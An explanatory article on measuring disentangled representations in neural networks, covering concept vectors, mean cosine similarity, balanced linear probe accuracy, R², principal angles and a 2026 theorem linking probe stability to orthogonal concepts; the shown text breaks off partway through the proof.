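# Concept orthogonality and linear probing as tests of disentangled representations in neural networks

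## Concepts, concept vectors and the idea of separate subspaces

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. An image classifier passes the pixels of a photograph through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous list into a new one, until the last layer produces an answer such as "cat". The list at a chosen layer is the network's *representation* (or *embedding*) of the photograph, and the part of the network up to that layer is the *encoder*. A representation carries many properties of the input at once, such as an object's colour and shape. Researchers call it *disentangled* if it keeps these properties separate, but they define "separate" in different ways.

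Two measurements that take little compute are common in this work. One is the mean cosine similarity between vectors that represent different properties, which shows whether the vectors are perpendicular. The other is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the representation, using data in which every combination of properties is equally common.

### Points in a space, cells in a grid

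A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 512 numbers marks a point in a 512-dimensional space. ResNet18, a small image network that *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) used as one of its test cases, has representations of this size. Larger networks use thousands of dimensions. Such spaces can't be drawn, but lengths and angles in them follow the same formulas as on paper, so two-dimensional pictures are a fair guide to most of what follows.

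Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, call a property such as colour a *concept* and each of its settings, such as red, a *concept value*. Three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle) form a grid of nine cells, one for each combination. Ten concepts with ten values each give ten billion cells, and no dataset fills a grid that large. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that most cells of a noun-by-adjective grid were empty, with pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rare or absent.

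The grid leaves out some information. For example, an image of a red square beside a blue circle contains two colours and two shapes, but a list of concept values does not record which colour belongs to which shape. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) concede this in a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, but argue that any adequate model of the world must at least tell the basic concepts apart.

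### A picture in the plane

Suppose a network represents colored shapes as vectors with two coordinates, which can be drawn as arrows from the origin. Red is (1, 0), pointing east, and blue is (−1, 0), pointing west. Square is (0, 1), pointing north, and circle is (0, −1), pointing south. Vectors are added coordinate by coordinate, so the network represents a red square as red plus square, which is (1, 1).

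In a real network, these vectors have to be estimated. Researchers usually estimate the *concept vector* for red by averaging the representations of all the red inputs, so that differences in shape, position and background cancel out. Subtracting the concept vector for blue from the one for red gives a *difference vector*, here (2, 0), which is the change in the representation when a blue object turns red.

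The *cosine* of the angle between two vectors measures how far they agree in direction, whatever their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite vectors, and 0 for vectors at right angles, which are called *orthogonal*. The vectors for red and square have a cosine of 0. Those for red and blue have a cosine of −1, but they belong to the same concept, and Uselis and colleagues' 2026 theory places no condition on such pairs. The *cross-concept cosine* compares only vectors of different concepts.

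A *subspace* is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin. In the toy network, the east-west line is the colour subspace and the north-south line is the shape subspace. A concept may need more than a line. Three colours equally far from one another need a plane, and so do three such shapes. In four dimensions, the two planes can be completely orthogonal, meaning that every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other.

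The toy network also has *linear factorisation*, meaning that each representation is the sum of one vector per concept. Nine combinations of colour and shape then need only six vectors. As Uselis and colleagues point out, being able to read a network's concepts correctly does not guarantee that it has this property.

A *linear probe* reads a concept from the network's representations. A researcher freezes the network, collects representations with known labels, and trains a classifier that can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates for each concept value and pick the value with the highest score. In the plane, this gives a straight boundary. To read colour from the toy network, the probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate. The probe is limited to straight boundaries because a flexible enough classifier could score perfectly by memorising the labels, as long as the encoder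 gives different inputs different representations.

### Three things called disentanglement

The oldest sense of "disentangled" in machine learning is *one concept per coordinate*. The idea that each feature of a code should match one factor of variation goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, illustrate the ideal with images of faces, where one number represents face size, another hairstyle and another eye colour. Their standard score for it, DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), requires a dataset whose true factors are known.

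DCI starts with a predictor for each factor, trained on the representation. The trained predictors yield a table of importances, with one row per coordinate and one column per factor. Disentanglement looks along the rows. If *P* is the share of coordinate *i*'s importance that goes to each of the *K* factors, the coordinate's score is

*D*ᵢ = 1 − *H*(*P*ᵢ),

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares spread, with logarithms to base *K*. A coordinate that matters for one factor only scores 1, and a coordinate that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives unimportant coordinates little weight. Completeness does the same down the columns and asks whether one coordinate suffices for each factor. Informativeness is simply how well the predictors do.

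Eastwood and Williams tested the DCI scores on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot with five known factors, two for pose and three for colour. With linear predictors, principal components analysis (a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variation) scored 0.29 for disentanglement, and InfoGAN, a generative network designed to learn interpretable codes, scored 0.75. With random forests, which are non-linear, the same two codes scored 0.50 and 0.91. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which predictor was used.

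A more serious difficulty is that DCI depends on the choice of axes. Turn the toy network's plane by 45 degrees anticlockwise. Every distance and every angle stays as it was, but the coordinates change:

| Combination | Before | After | Sum of new coordinates | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
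| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | −1.41 | −1.41 |

Each new coordinate is as important for predicting colour as for predicting shape, so disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0. For example, the first coordinate is 0 for both a red square and a blue circle. A linear probe can still recover colour perfectly from the sum of the coordinates, and shape from their difference. The vectors for red and square are now (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their cosine is still 0.

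The second sense of disentanglement, *one concept per subspace, in any orientation*, still holds after the rotation. The cross-concept cosine and the linear probe both test for disentanglement in this sense, because rotating the whole space affects neither.

Eastwood and Williams themselves noted that some data determine the underlying factors only up to a rotation, in which case informativeness remains valid but the other two scores do not. In a 2022 follow-up, Eastwood and colleagues linearly mixed the seven true factors behind a set of robot-arm photographs, so that every coordinate held some of every factor. Disentanglement was 0.13 (in theory it should be 0), while a linear probe achieved a perfect informativeness score of 1.0. Their mixing was not a rotation, so the result concerns what a probe can read, not the angles between directions. The ResNet18 representation of the same photographs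 scored similarly without any deliberate mixing, with disentanglement of 0.16 and informativeness of 0.99, so its coordinates mix the factors but retain nearly all the information about them.

The coordinate sense is still relevant to language models. For years the usual view was that single neurons, the hidden units inside a layer, respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for this and that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The opposing evidence concerns how many neurons a model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai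 (2026) reported that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many active neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Even if Cammarata is right, the subspace question stays open, because each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the running representation that the layers share, and that vector can point in any direction.

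The third sense is *independent change*, meaning that altering one concept leaves the others unchanged. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases a formal definition on this idea. In its example, a small grid world, one object moves up, down, left or right and steps through a circle of hues. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into subspaces so that changing the hue moves the point only within the colour subspace, and changing the position moves it only within the position subspaces. The definition does not fix the axes within a subspace, and the position axes can be rotated to any angle. Some factors cannot be separated under this definition. The three rotations of a solid object must share a single subspace, because turning the object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making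 the same turns in reverse order.

The definition overlaps with the subspace sense but does not require right angles, so concept vectors can satisfy it even when their cosine is far from zero. If red and blue stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) but the shape axis is tilted so that square is (0.71, 0.71) and circle is (−0.71, −0.71), the cosine between red and square is 0.71. Each combination is still the sum of its two concept vectors, and swapping square for circle moves the point along the shape axis by the same step whatever the colour. A linear probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gets 1 for every red object and −1 for every blue one. Both concepts can still be read perfectly, and each can change without the other.

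Independence is not always desirable. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) observe that concepts in real data are often correlated, as the labels in a widely used collection of bird photographs are. They object to scores that count every such dependence as a fault. They also trained two networks on a toy task with three independent concepts. Both networks predicted the concepts equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the learned concepts were much more strongly correlated in one network than in the other.

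### Why separation matters

One reason this matters is that some combinations of concepts may be missing from the training data. A network trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles should also recognise a blue square, an ability researchers call *compositional generalisation*. A probe's ability to do this depends on where the encoder puts the new combination. In the original toy network, a colour probe trained on the three familiar combinations has its boundary along the north-south line, and the blue square at (−1, 1) falls on the correct side. If the encoder had put the blue square at (0.5, 3) instead, the same probe would classify it as red, but a probe trained on all four combinations could separate the colours without error using a tilted straight boundary. A probe trained on every combination can therefore score perfectly on a representation where it would have failed with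 one combination missing. Uselis and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an orange square.

Others want to remove a concept. A company might want representations of job applicants' photographs from which no later model can infer ethnicity. If ethnicity has its own subspace, at right angles to everything else, one can flatten that subspace without losing anything else. If the axes are tilted, flattening one concept also distorts others. In the tilted example, flattening the shape direction shrinks the distance between red and blue by about 30%, which matters when the data are noisy. One can also check the result with linear classifiers. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021), which studied how to separate chosen image attributes from everything else, trained such classifiers on the remainder to see how much of the chosen attributes had leaked into it.

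A third use is *steering*, in which researchers add a vector to the representation while the network runs to change its output. For example, they might want to make a language model's answers more formal without changing the facts in them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists probes and steering vectors among the current tools for detecting and controlling what a model does. Steering places more demands on a representation than probing does, because the later layers have to respond to the edited vector as intended, and a separately trained classifier cannot show whether they will.

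People who report that a network's concepts are separate hope that the network will handle new combinations of them, and that each concept can be removed or steered without affecting the others. They have usually measured the cosine between concept vectors computed from averages, and the accuracy of a probe trained on every combination of concepts. The question is how far a low cross-concept cosine and a high balanced probe accuracy support those hopes.

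## How mean cosine similarity and balanced probe accuracy are computed

In their 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues trained image networks on some combinations of two concepts. They then froze each network and ran it on 100 images of every combination, including those it had never seen. For handwritten digits in ten colours, that makes 10,000 images. They used the representations of these images to compute the mean cosine between the two concepts' vectors, the accuracy of linear probes, and *R*², which measures how closely the representations follow linear factorisation.

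### Concept vectors and their mean cosine

Write *f*(*x*) for the network's representation of an image *x*, and **m** for the average representation of all the images. The concept vector for colour *i*, minus this overall average, is

**u**ᵢ = (average of *f*(*x*) over images with colour *i*) − **m**

Subtracting **m** is called *centring*. The vector **v**ⱼ for shape *j* is computed in the same way. If there are *n*₁ colours and *n*₂ shapes, the measure is the average over every pairing of a colour with a shape:

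mean cosine = (1 / *n*₁*n*₂) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(**u**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ)

With ten colours and ten digits, this is an average of 100 cosines.

The averaging step comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023), which studies networks that match images with text. One of its examples uses six phrases that combine three colours with "bike" and "house". The vector for "green" is the average of the vectors for "green bike" and "green house", minus the average for all six phrases. It therefore depends on the nouns paired with "green", and because "green house" has a meaning of its own, including it shifts the vector towards that meaning.

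Trager and colleagues also proved that centring makes the concept vectors unique. Suppose every representation is exactly a colour vector plus a shape vector. Adding a fixed vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves the sums unchanged but changes the cosines between colours and shapes. Centring requires the colour vectors to sum to zero and the shape vectors to sum to zero, with the overall average kept as a separate term, so only one set of vectors fits.

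The 2025 paper by Uselis and colleagues does not fully specify how it computes cosine similarity. The formula has no absolute value, and the main text does not mention centring. The appendix defines centred concept vectors for its proofs but does not specify whether the cosine uses them too. Taking absolute values or centring the vectors can greatly change the result.

### One representation, three mean cosines

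Let *c*₁ be +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, and let *c*₂ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Suppose a network represents each object as

**z** = **m** + *c*₁**a** + *c*₂**b**, with **m** = (5, 5), **a** = (1, 0) and **b** = (0.6, 0.8).

The red square is then at (6.6, 5.8), the red circle at (5.4, 4.2), the blue square at (4.6, 5.8) and the blue circle at (3.4, 4.2). The colour step **a** and the shape step **b** both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The large offset **m** is realistic because many network layers replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves the average representation far from the origin.

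Linear probes can classify both concepts without error. For shape, a probe can use the second coordinate, which is 5.8 for squares and 4.2 for circles. For colour, a probe can use 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second, which is 1.8 for red objects and 0.2 for blue ones.

The cosine depends on which vectors one compares:

| Vectors compared | Cosines | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
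|---|---|---|---|
| Raw concept averages | 0.994, 0.998, 0.996, 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Centred concept averages | 0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Difference vectors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The raw averages are (6, 5) for red and (5.6, 5.8) for square. Both consist mostly of the offset **m**, so they point in nearly the same direction. Even if the shape step were (0, 1), perpendicular to the colour step, the mean of the raw cosines would fall only to 0.990, so a raw cosine near 1 mainly reflects **m**.

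Centring removes the offset and leaves **a** for red, −**a** for blue, **b** for square and −**b** for circle. Two of the four cosines are positive and two are negative, and they cancel exactly whatever the angle between **a** and **b**. The signed mean would be 0 even if **a** and **b** were the same vector, in which case the network would put red circles and blue squares at the same point and no probe could tell them apart.

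This cancellation occurs whenever either concept has only two values. The mean of all the cross-concept cosines equals the dot product (the cosine before dividing by lengths) of the average colour vector and the average shape vector, where each vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging. A concept with two values has two centred vectors that point in opposite directions, so its average is zero and the signed mean is zero too. With more values, the centred vectors still add up to zero, but their scaled versions may not, so the cancellation can be incomplete. For example, if each concept has three values, at −1.5, −0.5 and 2 along its own line, and the two lines have a cosine of 0.6, the signed mean is 0.07 and the mean of the absolute values is 0.6.

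In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues describe a version that avoids the problem. They centre the vectors within each concept, scale them to length 1 and average the absolute values of the cosines, which gives 0.6 in the example. The values in the 2025 paper probably did not come from a signed mean of centred vectors either, because that mean should stay close to zero whatever a network has learned, while the published values fall as the training data become more diverse.

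The theory in the 2026 paper requires every difference vector from one concept to be perpendicular to every difference vector from another. For example, red minus blue must be perpendicular to square minus circle. Cosines between differences also need absolute values, because the order of subtraction is arbitrary and reversing one difference turns 0.6 into −0.6. The differences are all perpendicular across concepts exactly when the centred vectors are, because each kind of vector is a linear combination of the other kind. The mean absolute cosine is therefore zero for both kinds or for neither. Above zero, the two means can differ if a concept has more than two values.

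A mean cosine is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the vectors were centred, whether they are concept averages or differences, and whether the mean is signed or absolute. A signed mean may be near 0 because positive and negative cosines cancel, and a mean for uncentred vectors may be near 1 because they share an offset unrelated to either concept.

### What the average hides, and principal angles

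Taking absolute values stops positive and negative cosines from cancelling, but the mean can still hide a large one. Ten concepts form 45 pairs. If 44 pairs have a cosine of 0.02 and one has 0.9, the mean is 0.04. A reader who took this to mean that all the concepts are nearly orthogonal would be wrong about the last pair. The standard deviation across pairs can help a reader notice the problem, since here it is 0.13, about three times the mean. Uselis and colleagues report the full table of concept pairs for each network, along with the averages and standard deviations across pairs. Reporting the largest entry would be even simpler.

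A related problem arises within a single pair of concepts when each needs a subspace of many dimensions. Suppose colour and shape each occupy ten dimensions, and the two subspaces share one axis but are otherwise perpendicular. Each subspace then has a basis of ten perpendicular unit vectors, one of which lies along the shared axis. Of the 100 cosines between the two sets of vectors, one is 1 and the other 99 are 0, so the mean is 0.01. Yet erasing the colour subspace would also erase one of the ten shape directions.

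The mean of 0.01 also depends on an arbitrary choice of ten vectors to represent each subspace. Rotating these vectors within their subspace until they all have equal components along the shared axis leaves the subspaces unchanged but makes every cosine, and therefore the mean, 0.1.

*Principal angles* do not depend on this choice. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. In practice, one builds matrices *Q* and *S*, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and computes the singular values of *Q*ᵀ*S*, which are the cosines of the principal angles. In the ten-dimensional example, the smallest angle is 0 degrees and the other nine are 90 degrees.

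*Projection overlap* condenses the angles into one number:

overlap = (sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles) / (dimension of the smaller subspace)

The mean squared cosine of the principal angles is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one subspace lies inside the other. It is 0.36 for the two lines at a cosine of 0.6, and 0.1 for the ten-dimensional subspaces with a shared axis. The value of 0.1 reflects fairly well how much those subspaces share on average, but it does not show that they share one direction entirely, so the smallest principal angle should also be reported.

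The mean cosine can give a very different result from the principal angle and the overlap, even in a plane. If three colours lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the shape axis is parallel to one side, every direction that encodes shape also encodes colour, so the principal angle is 0 and the overlap is 1. The mean absolute cosine, however, is 0.58 for centred vectors and 0.67 for difference vectors, which suggests partial separation.

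Principal angles treat all directions in a subspace as equally important. The centred vectors for ten values can span nine dimensions, some of which may be little more than estimation noise, and a small angle between two noisy directions isn't meaningful. One remedy is to keep only the directions that account for most of the variation. To measure how many dimensions a concept uses, Uselis and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance among its vectors. In a version of OpenCLIP, a network trained on images and captions, six object sizes in a set of drawn shapes needed one direction, while ten vertical positions in a set of robot-arm photographs needed four. The same cut-off can be applied before computing principal angles, though the smallest angle must still be compared with what chance would produce.

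### The companion score for linear factorisation

The cosine describes the angles between concept vectors. It does not show whether those vectors add up to the representations they are meant to explain. That is the purpose of *R*². If **u**(*x*) and **v**(*x*) are the centred vectors for the colour and shape of image *x*, then

*R*² = 1 − Σₓ ‖*f*(*x*) − **m** − **u**(*x*) − **v**(*x*)‖² / Σₓ ‖*f*(*x*) − **m**‖²

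The numerator adds up the squared distances between the representations and their reconstructions from the two concept vectors. The denominator adds up the squared distances between the representations and their overall average. A score of 1 means that every reconstruction is exact, and a score of 0 means that the reconstructions are no better than predicting the overall average for every representation. Trager and colleagues proved that simple averages give the closest additive approximation when all combinations have equal weight, so no other choice of concept vectors can give a higher *R*² on balanced data.

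*R*² also depends on centring. The formula in the 2025 paper by Uselis and colleagues has no **m** in the numerator, which works if one has already subtracted the average from all the representations. In the two-dimensional example, *R*² is 1 when one handles the average correctly. If one adds the centred vectors but leaves out **m**, each reconstruction is off by (5, 5). The squared error is then 50, against an average squared spread of 2, so *R*² is −24.

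A perfect score is demanding because it requires colours and shapes to combine additively. With ten of each, all 100 combinations must then fit into at most 19 dimensions, by a bound that Trager and colleagues derived. The score doesn't measure angles, so the example has an *R*² of 1 although its colour and shape steps are far from perpendicular. In a 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues constructed three-dimensional representations with *R*² as low as 0.32 that linear probes still classify without error. This is possible because probes are accurate whenever each point is on the correct side of every boundary, and points can move far from their additive positions without crossing one.

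Two other things can distort the score. The first paper's *R*² counts all variation in the representations, so a network that also records an object's position scores lower even if it combines colour and shape perfectly. Uselis and colleagues therefore reported their geometric measures only for networks they had trained themselves and not for large pretrained ones. A few dominant directions can also raise the score. In an illustration from the 2026 paper, a two-dimensional representation contained no information about one of its two concepts, yet *R*² was 0.991 because the other concept accounted for nearly all the variance.

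Uselis and colleagues now deal with both problems before computing *R*². They first project the representations onto the directions used by linear probes, which discards most of the unrelated information. Then they whiten the result, rescaling it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the illustration, whitening lowered the score from 0.991 to 0.564. That is still high for a representation that lacks a concept, because each direction in a whitened plane supplies half the variance. One well-represented concept is therefore enough for a score of about 0.5. A whitened *R*² also needs a baseline. The researchers compute the cosine in the original space, so the two published numbers describe the same network in different coordinates.

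### Balanced probe accuracy

The other main measure does not use concept vectors. If **w**ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are a linear colour probe's weights and constant for colour *i*, its accuracy on *N* held-out images is

*A*(colour) = (1/*N*) Σₓ 1[the *i* with the largest **w**ᵢ · *f*(*x*) + *t*ᵢ is the colour of *x*],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second probe gives *A*(shape), and the reported figure is the average over the concepts:

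balanced probe accuracy = (*A*(colour) + *A*(shape)) / 2

"Balanced" means that the images used to train the probes and the held-out images used to test them both cover all the combinations equally. To get this balance, Uselis and colleagues merge the combinations they had used to train the network with those they had kept back.

To see why this is necessary, suppose a dataset has two colours and two shapes, and 95% of the images show either a red square or a blue circle, in equal numbers. The remaining 5% are red circles and blue squares. A probe that predicts "square" for every red image and "circle" for every blue one is right 95% of the time without using any information about shape. On balanced data, where each combination makes up a quarter of the images, the same probe is right only about the red squares and blue circles, so it scores 50%, the same as chance.

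Balancing only the test images would show that this probe relies on colour, but not whether a better probe exists. The representation might contain a clear shape direction that the probe did not learn to use because colour worked nearly as well during training. If the training images are balanced too, colour no longer helps to predict shape, so the probe can score well only by using information about shape itself. A low score is then evidence that the representation lacks a clear shape direction.

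### Where the balanced probe comes from

Uselis and colleagues took this method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which studies classifiers that rely on misleading cues. One of its test cases is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The four groups in the training set have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. The two largest, in which bird and background match, make up 95% of the total.

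Kirichenko and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 98.1% for a standard network trained on these images, weighting each group by its share of the training data. Accuracy on the worst group was 74.9%. They then froze everything except the last layer, which is a linear classifier, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 92.9%, while the weighted mean fell to 94.2%. Both classifiers used the same representation but were fitted to different data.

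A separate test supports the conclusion that the network had learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. For a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

They also used the method only as a measurement, which they called decoded accuracy. The top half of each image in this experiment showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise, and the bottom half showed something harder, such as a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the halves always matched during training, the networks used only the top and were wrong on every image in the worst mismatched group. A linear classifier trained on balanced data could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. It could do so reliably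 for the cars and trucks only if the networks' training data had included some mismatched images. Decoded accuracy can therefore be low, and it was low in the case where one would most expect the network to have ignored the harder concept.

In work on disentanglement, Uselis and colleagues average accuracy over all the images and then over the concepts, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues report accuracy for the worst group. An average hides weak spots here just as it does with cosines. On a grid of ten colours and ten shapes, a shape probe that fails only on green triangles, but always fails on them, scores 99%. A network with 100% accuracy for colour and 60% for shape has a combined score of 80%. The worst cell is often more informative than the mean for someone interested in unusual combinations.

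### What balancing does not do

Machine-learning software normally uses *balanced accuracy* to mean accuracy averaged over classes, which is different from accuracy on balanced data. Averaging over classes corrects for one class being more common than another, but not for correlations between concepts. In the example with 95% matching images, squares and circles are equally common, and the probe that reads colour is right for 95% of each, so its class-averaged accuracy is still 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their method with earlier work that retrained the last layer on class-balanced data. Their method balances groups, which are combinations of class and misleading cue.

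Balancing also requires images of every combination. Researchers can discard images from large groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, but this does not help when a group is empty. In ImageNet-AO, a collection of images labelled with an adjective and a noun, Uselis and colleagues selected the 80 most common words of each kind. These make 6,400 combinations, for which they had only 3,243 images. They could not train probes on such data. They also could not rely on simple averages for the concept vectors, because the average for an adjective would reflect whichever nouns appeared with it. Instead, they solved a system of linear equations for all the concept vectors together and used the network's own representations of phrases as probes. Such gaps are why so much of the evidence comes from rendered images, for which researchers can produce every combination.

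The penalty used in training the probe can also affect its accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues had small balanced sets and many coordinates, so their retraining method penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours classifiers that use few coordinates. This penalty depends on the axes, so rotating the space can change the probe's accuracy. A penalty on the squared length of the weight vector does not have this effect. Anyone who uses probe accuracy to test for separate subspaces in any orientation should therefore say which penalty they applied.

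Finally, a researcher can balance only concepts that have labels. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the retraining method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A balanced probe has the same weakness. If the squares in a dataset are larger than the circles, a shape probe can score 100% by using size, even if the researcher has carefully balanced shape against colour.

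## Mathematical arguments for orthogonal concepts

A network can represent a red square as the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square without the two vectors being orthogonal. An argument that concepts should be orthogonal therefore needs a further assumption, and the published arguments differ mainly in that assumption.

### Additive vectors without right angles

Uselis and colleagues (2025) proved that additive representations allow a classifier to recognise every combination of two concepts after seeing only two combinations per value. With ten colours and ten digits, the classifier needs to see only 20 of the 100 combinations. The first colour appears with the first and second digits, the second colour with the second and third, and so on, until the tenth colour appears with the tenth and first digits.

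The proof begins with the average representation of the 20 combinations, which equals the average over all 100 because every colour and every digit appears equally often in the 20. Subtracting this average leaves 20 equations in 20 unknown vectors, and in each equation a colour vector plus a digit vector equals an observed vector. Solving them gives the vectors for all the colours and digits, and adding these in pairs gives the 80 unseen representations. A classifier can then identify the colour of any representation by projecting it onto the colour subspace.

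The result holds, but two details of the proof need correcting. First, the paper describes the equations as having full rank, which would mean that they have exactly one solution. The solution is unique only if the centred colour vectors must also add up to zero. Second, the proof describes the colour and digit subspaces as perpendicular, which the assumptions do not imply. The proposition assumes only that the vectors for *n* values of each concept jointly span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, here 19, and the proof uses this to rule out any direction that belongs to both subspaces. Without a shared direction, every vector splits into a colour part and a digit part in exactly one way, however small the angle between the subspaces.

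Uselis and colleagues concede that the dimension condition can fail when a concept has many values, because its vectors may occupy only a few dimensions, as when object sizes lie along a single line. They expect the condition can be relaxed. The first two steps do not depend on it, and the third requires only that two subspaces share no direction.

The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect a cosine of zero. However, it relies on solving the equations, which is not how people usually train classifiers. Take the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, in which the red square is at (6.6, 5.8), the red circle at (5.4, 4.2) and the blue circle at (3.4, 4.2). Blue circle plus red square minus red circle is (4.6, 5.8), exactly where the network puts the blue square. A colour probe trained in the standard way on the same three points puts its boundary halfway between the two circles, where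 the first coordinate is 4.4. The blue square's first coordinate is 4.6, which is on the red side of the boundary, so the probe misclassifies it as red.

### Where gradient descent puts the boundary

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a probe, changes the weights in small steps to reduce the classification error, usually measured by cross-entropy loss. When straight boundaries can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the one that leaves the widest gap between them, called the *maximum-margin* boundary. The training points on the edges of the gap are its *support vectors*.

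This boundary perpendicularly bisects the shortest line segment between the two classes, where each class includes all the weighted averages of its points. The probe's weight vector is parallel to that segment. In the example, the shortest segment from the blue circle to the red points ends at the red circle, so the boundary is vertical and unaffected by the slant of the shape axis.

### The 2026 theorem

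Uselis and colleagues (2026) asked what a representation must look like for probes trained in this way to succeed from incomplete data. They assume *k* concepts with two values each, one vector for each of the 2ᵏ combinations, and a separate probe for each concept. They consider two alternative collections of training sets from which the probes must succeed. The first contains every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is one more than half. The second contains every "cross", a set made of one combination and the *k* combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, each training set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first collection and 11 in the second. With two concepts, both collections consist of every set of three of the four combinations.

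The authors set three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: every combination has a region of the representation space that the probes assign to it.
- *Transferability*: probes trained on any listed set classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly. This implies divisibility.
- *Stability*: probes trained on any two listed sets give the same probabilities for every input.

They proved that if all three hold, every representation is a sum of one vector per concept,

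**z** = **u**₁ + **u**₂ + … + **u**ₖ,

and the difference between the two vectors of one concept is orthogonal to the difference between the two vectors of any other.

A small calculation shows which requirement leads to the right angle. We remove the offset from the earlier example and reduce the cosine between the colour and shape steps from 0.6 to 0.3, keeping their lengths the same. We then train a colour probe on each set of three combinations. The table gives each probe's score for every combination, scaled so that the support vectors score 1 or −1. A positive score means red.

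| Left out of training | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1.6 | 1 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

All the scores have the correct sign, so the colour probe transfers, and by symmetry so does the shape probe. But the blue square scores −0.4 (a 60% probability of blue) when it is missing from training and −1 (73%) when it is present, which violates stability. If the steps were perpendicular, every score would be 1 or −1.

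For steps of equal length with a positive cosine *s*, the missing blue square scores −1 + 2*s*. Transfer therefore works up to a cosine of 0.5, while exact stability requires a cosine of 0. The limit for transfer also depends on the lengths of the steps. If the shape step is five times as long as the colour step, the colour probe fails above a cosine of 0.1. Because the cosine doesn't include these lengths, transfer can work for one pair of concepts and fail for another with the same cosine.

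### How the proof works

Uselis and colleagues replace each trained probe with the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches, scaled as in the table. Without this scaling, gradient descent would keep lengthening the weights and push all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. In that limit, any two probes that classify a point the same way would also agree on its probability, so stability would add almost nothing to transferability.

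The proof first shows that every point is a support vector. The red square is the only red example in some training sets, such as the cross made of the blue square, the red square and the blue circle. A maximum-margin classifier always has at least one support vector in each class, so a colour probe trained on such a set must give the red square a score of exactly 1. By stability, the colour probes from all the other training sets must also give it a score of 1. The same reasoning applies to every combination, so all red points score 1 and all blue points −1, whatever their other concepts.

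Now take any point **p**, and let **p**′ be the point for the same combination with concept *i* flipped. In the cross centred on **p**, the point **p**′ is the only example with its value of concept *i*. The shortest segment between the classes therefore starts at **p**′ and ends at **y**, some weighted average of **p** and its other neighbours. In the cross centred on **p**′, the roles are reversed, and the segment runs from **p** to **y**′, a weighted average of **p**′ and its other neighbours. Stability makes the two probes identical, so the segments have the same length and opposite directions:

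**y** − **p**′ = **p** − **y**′.

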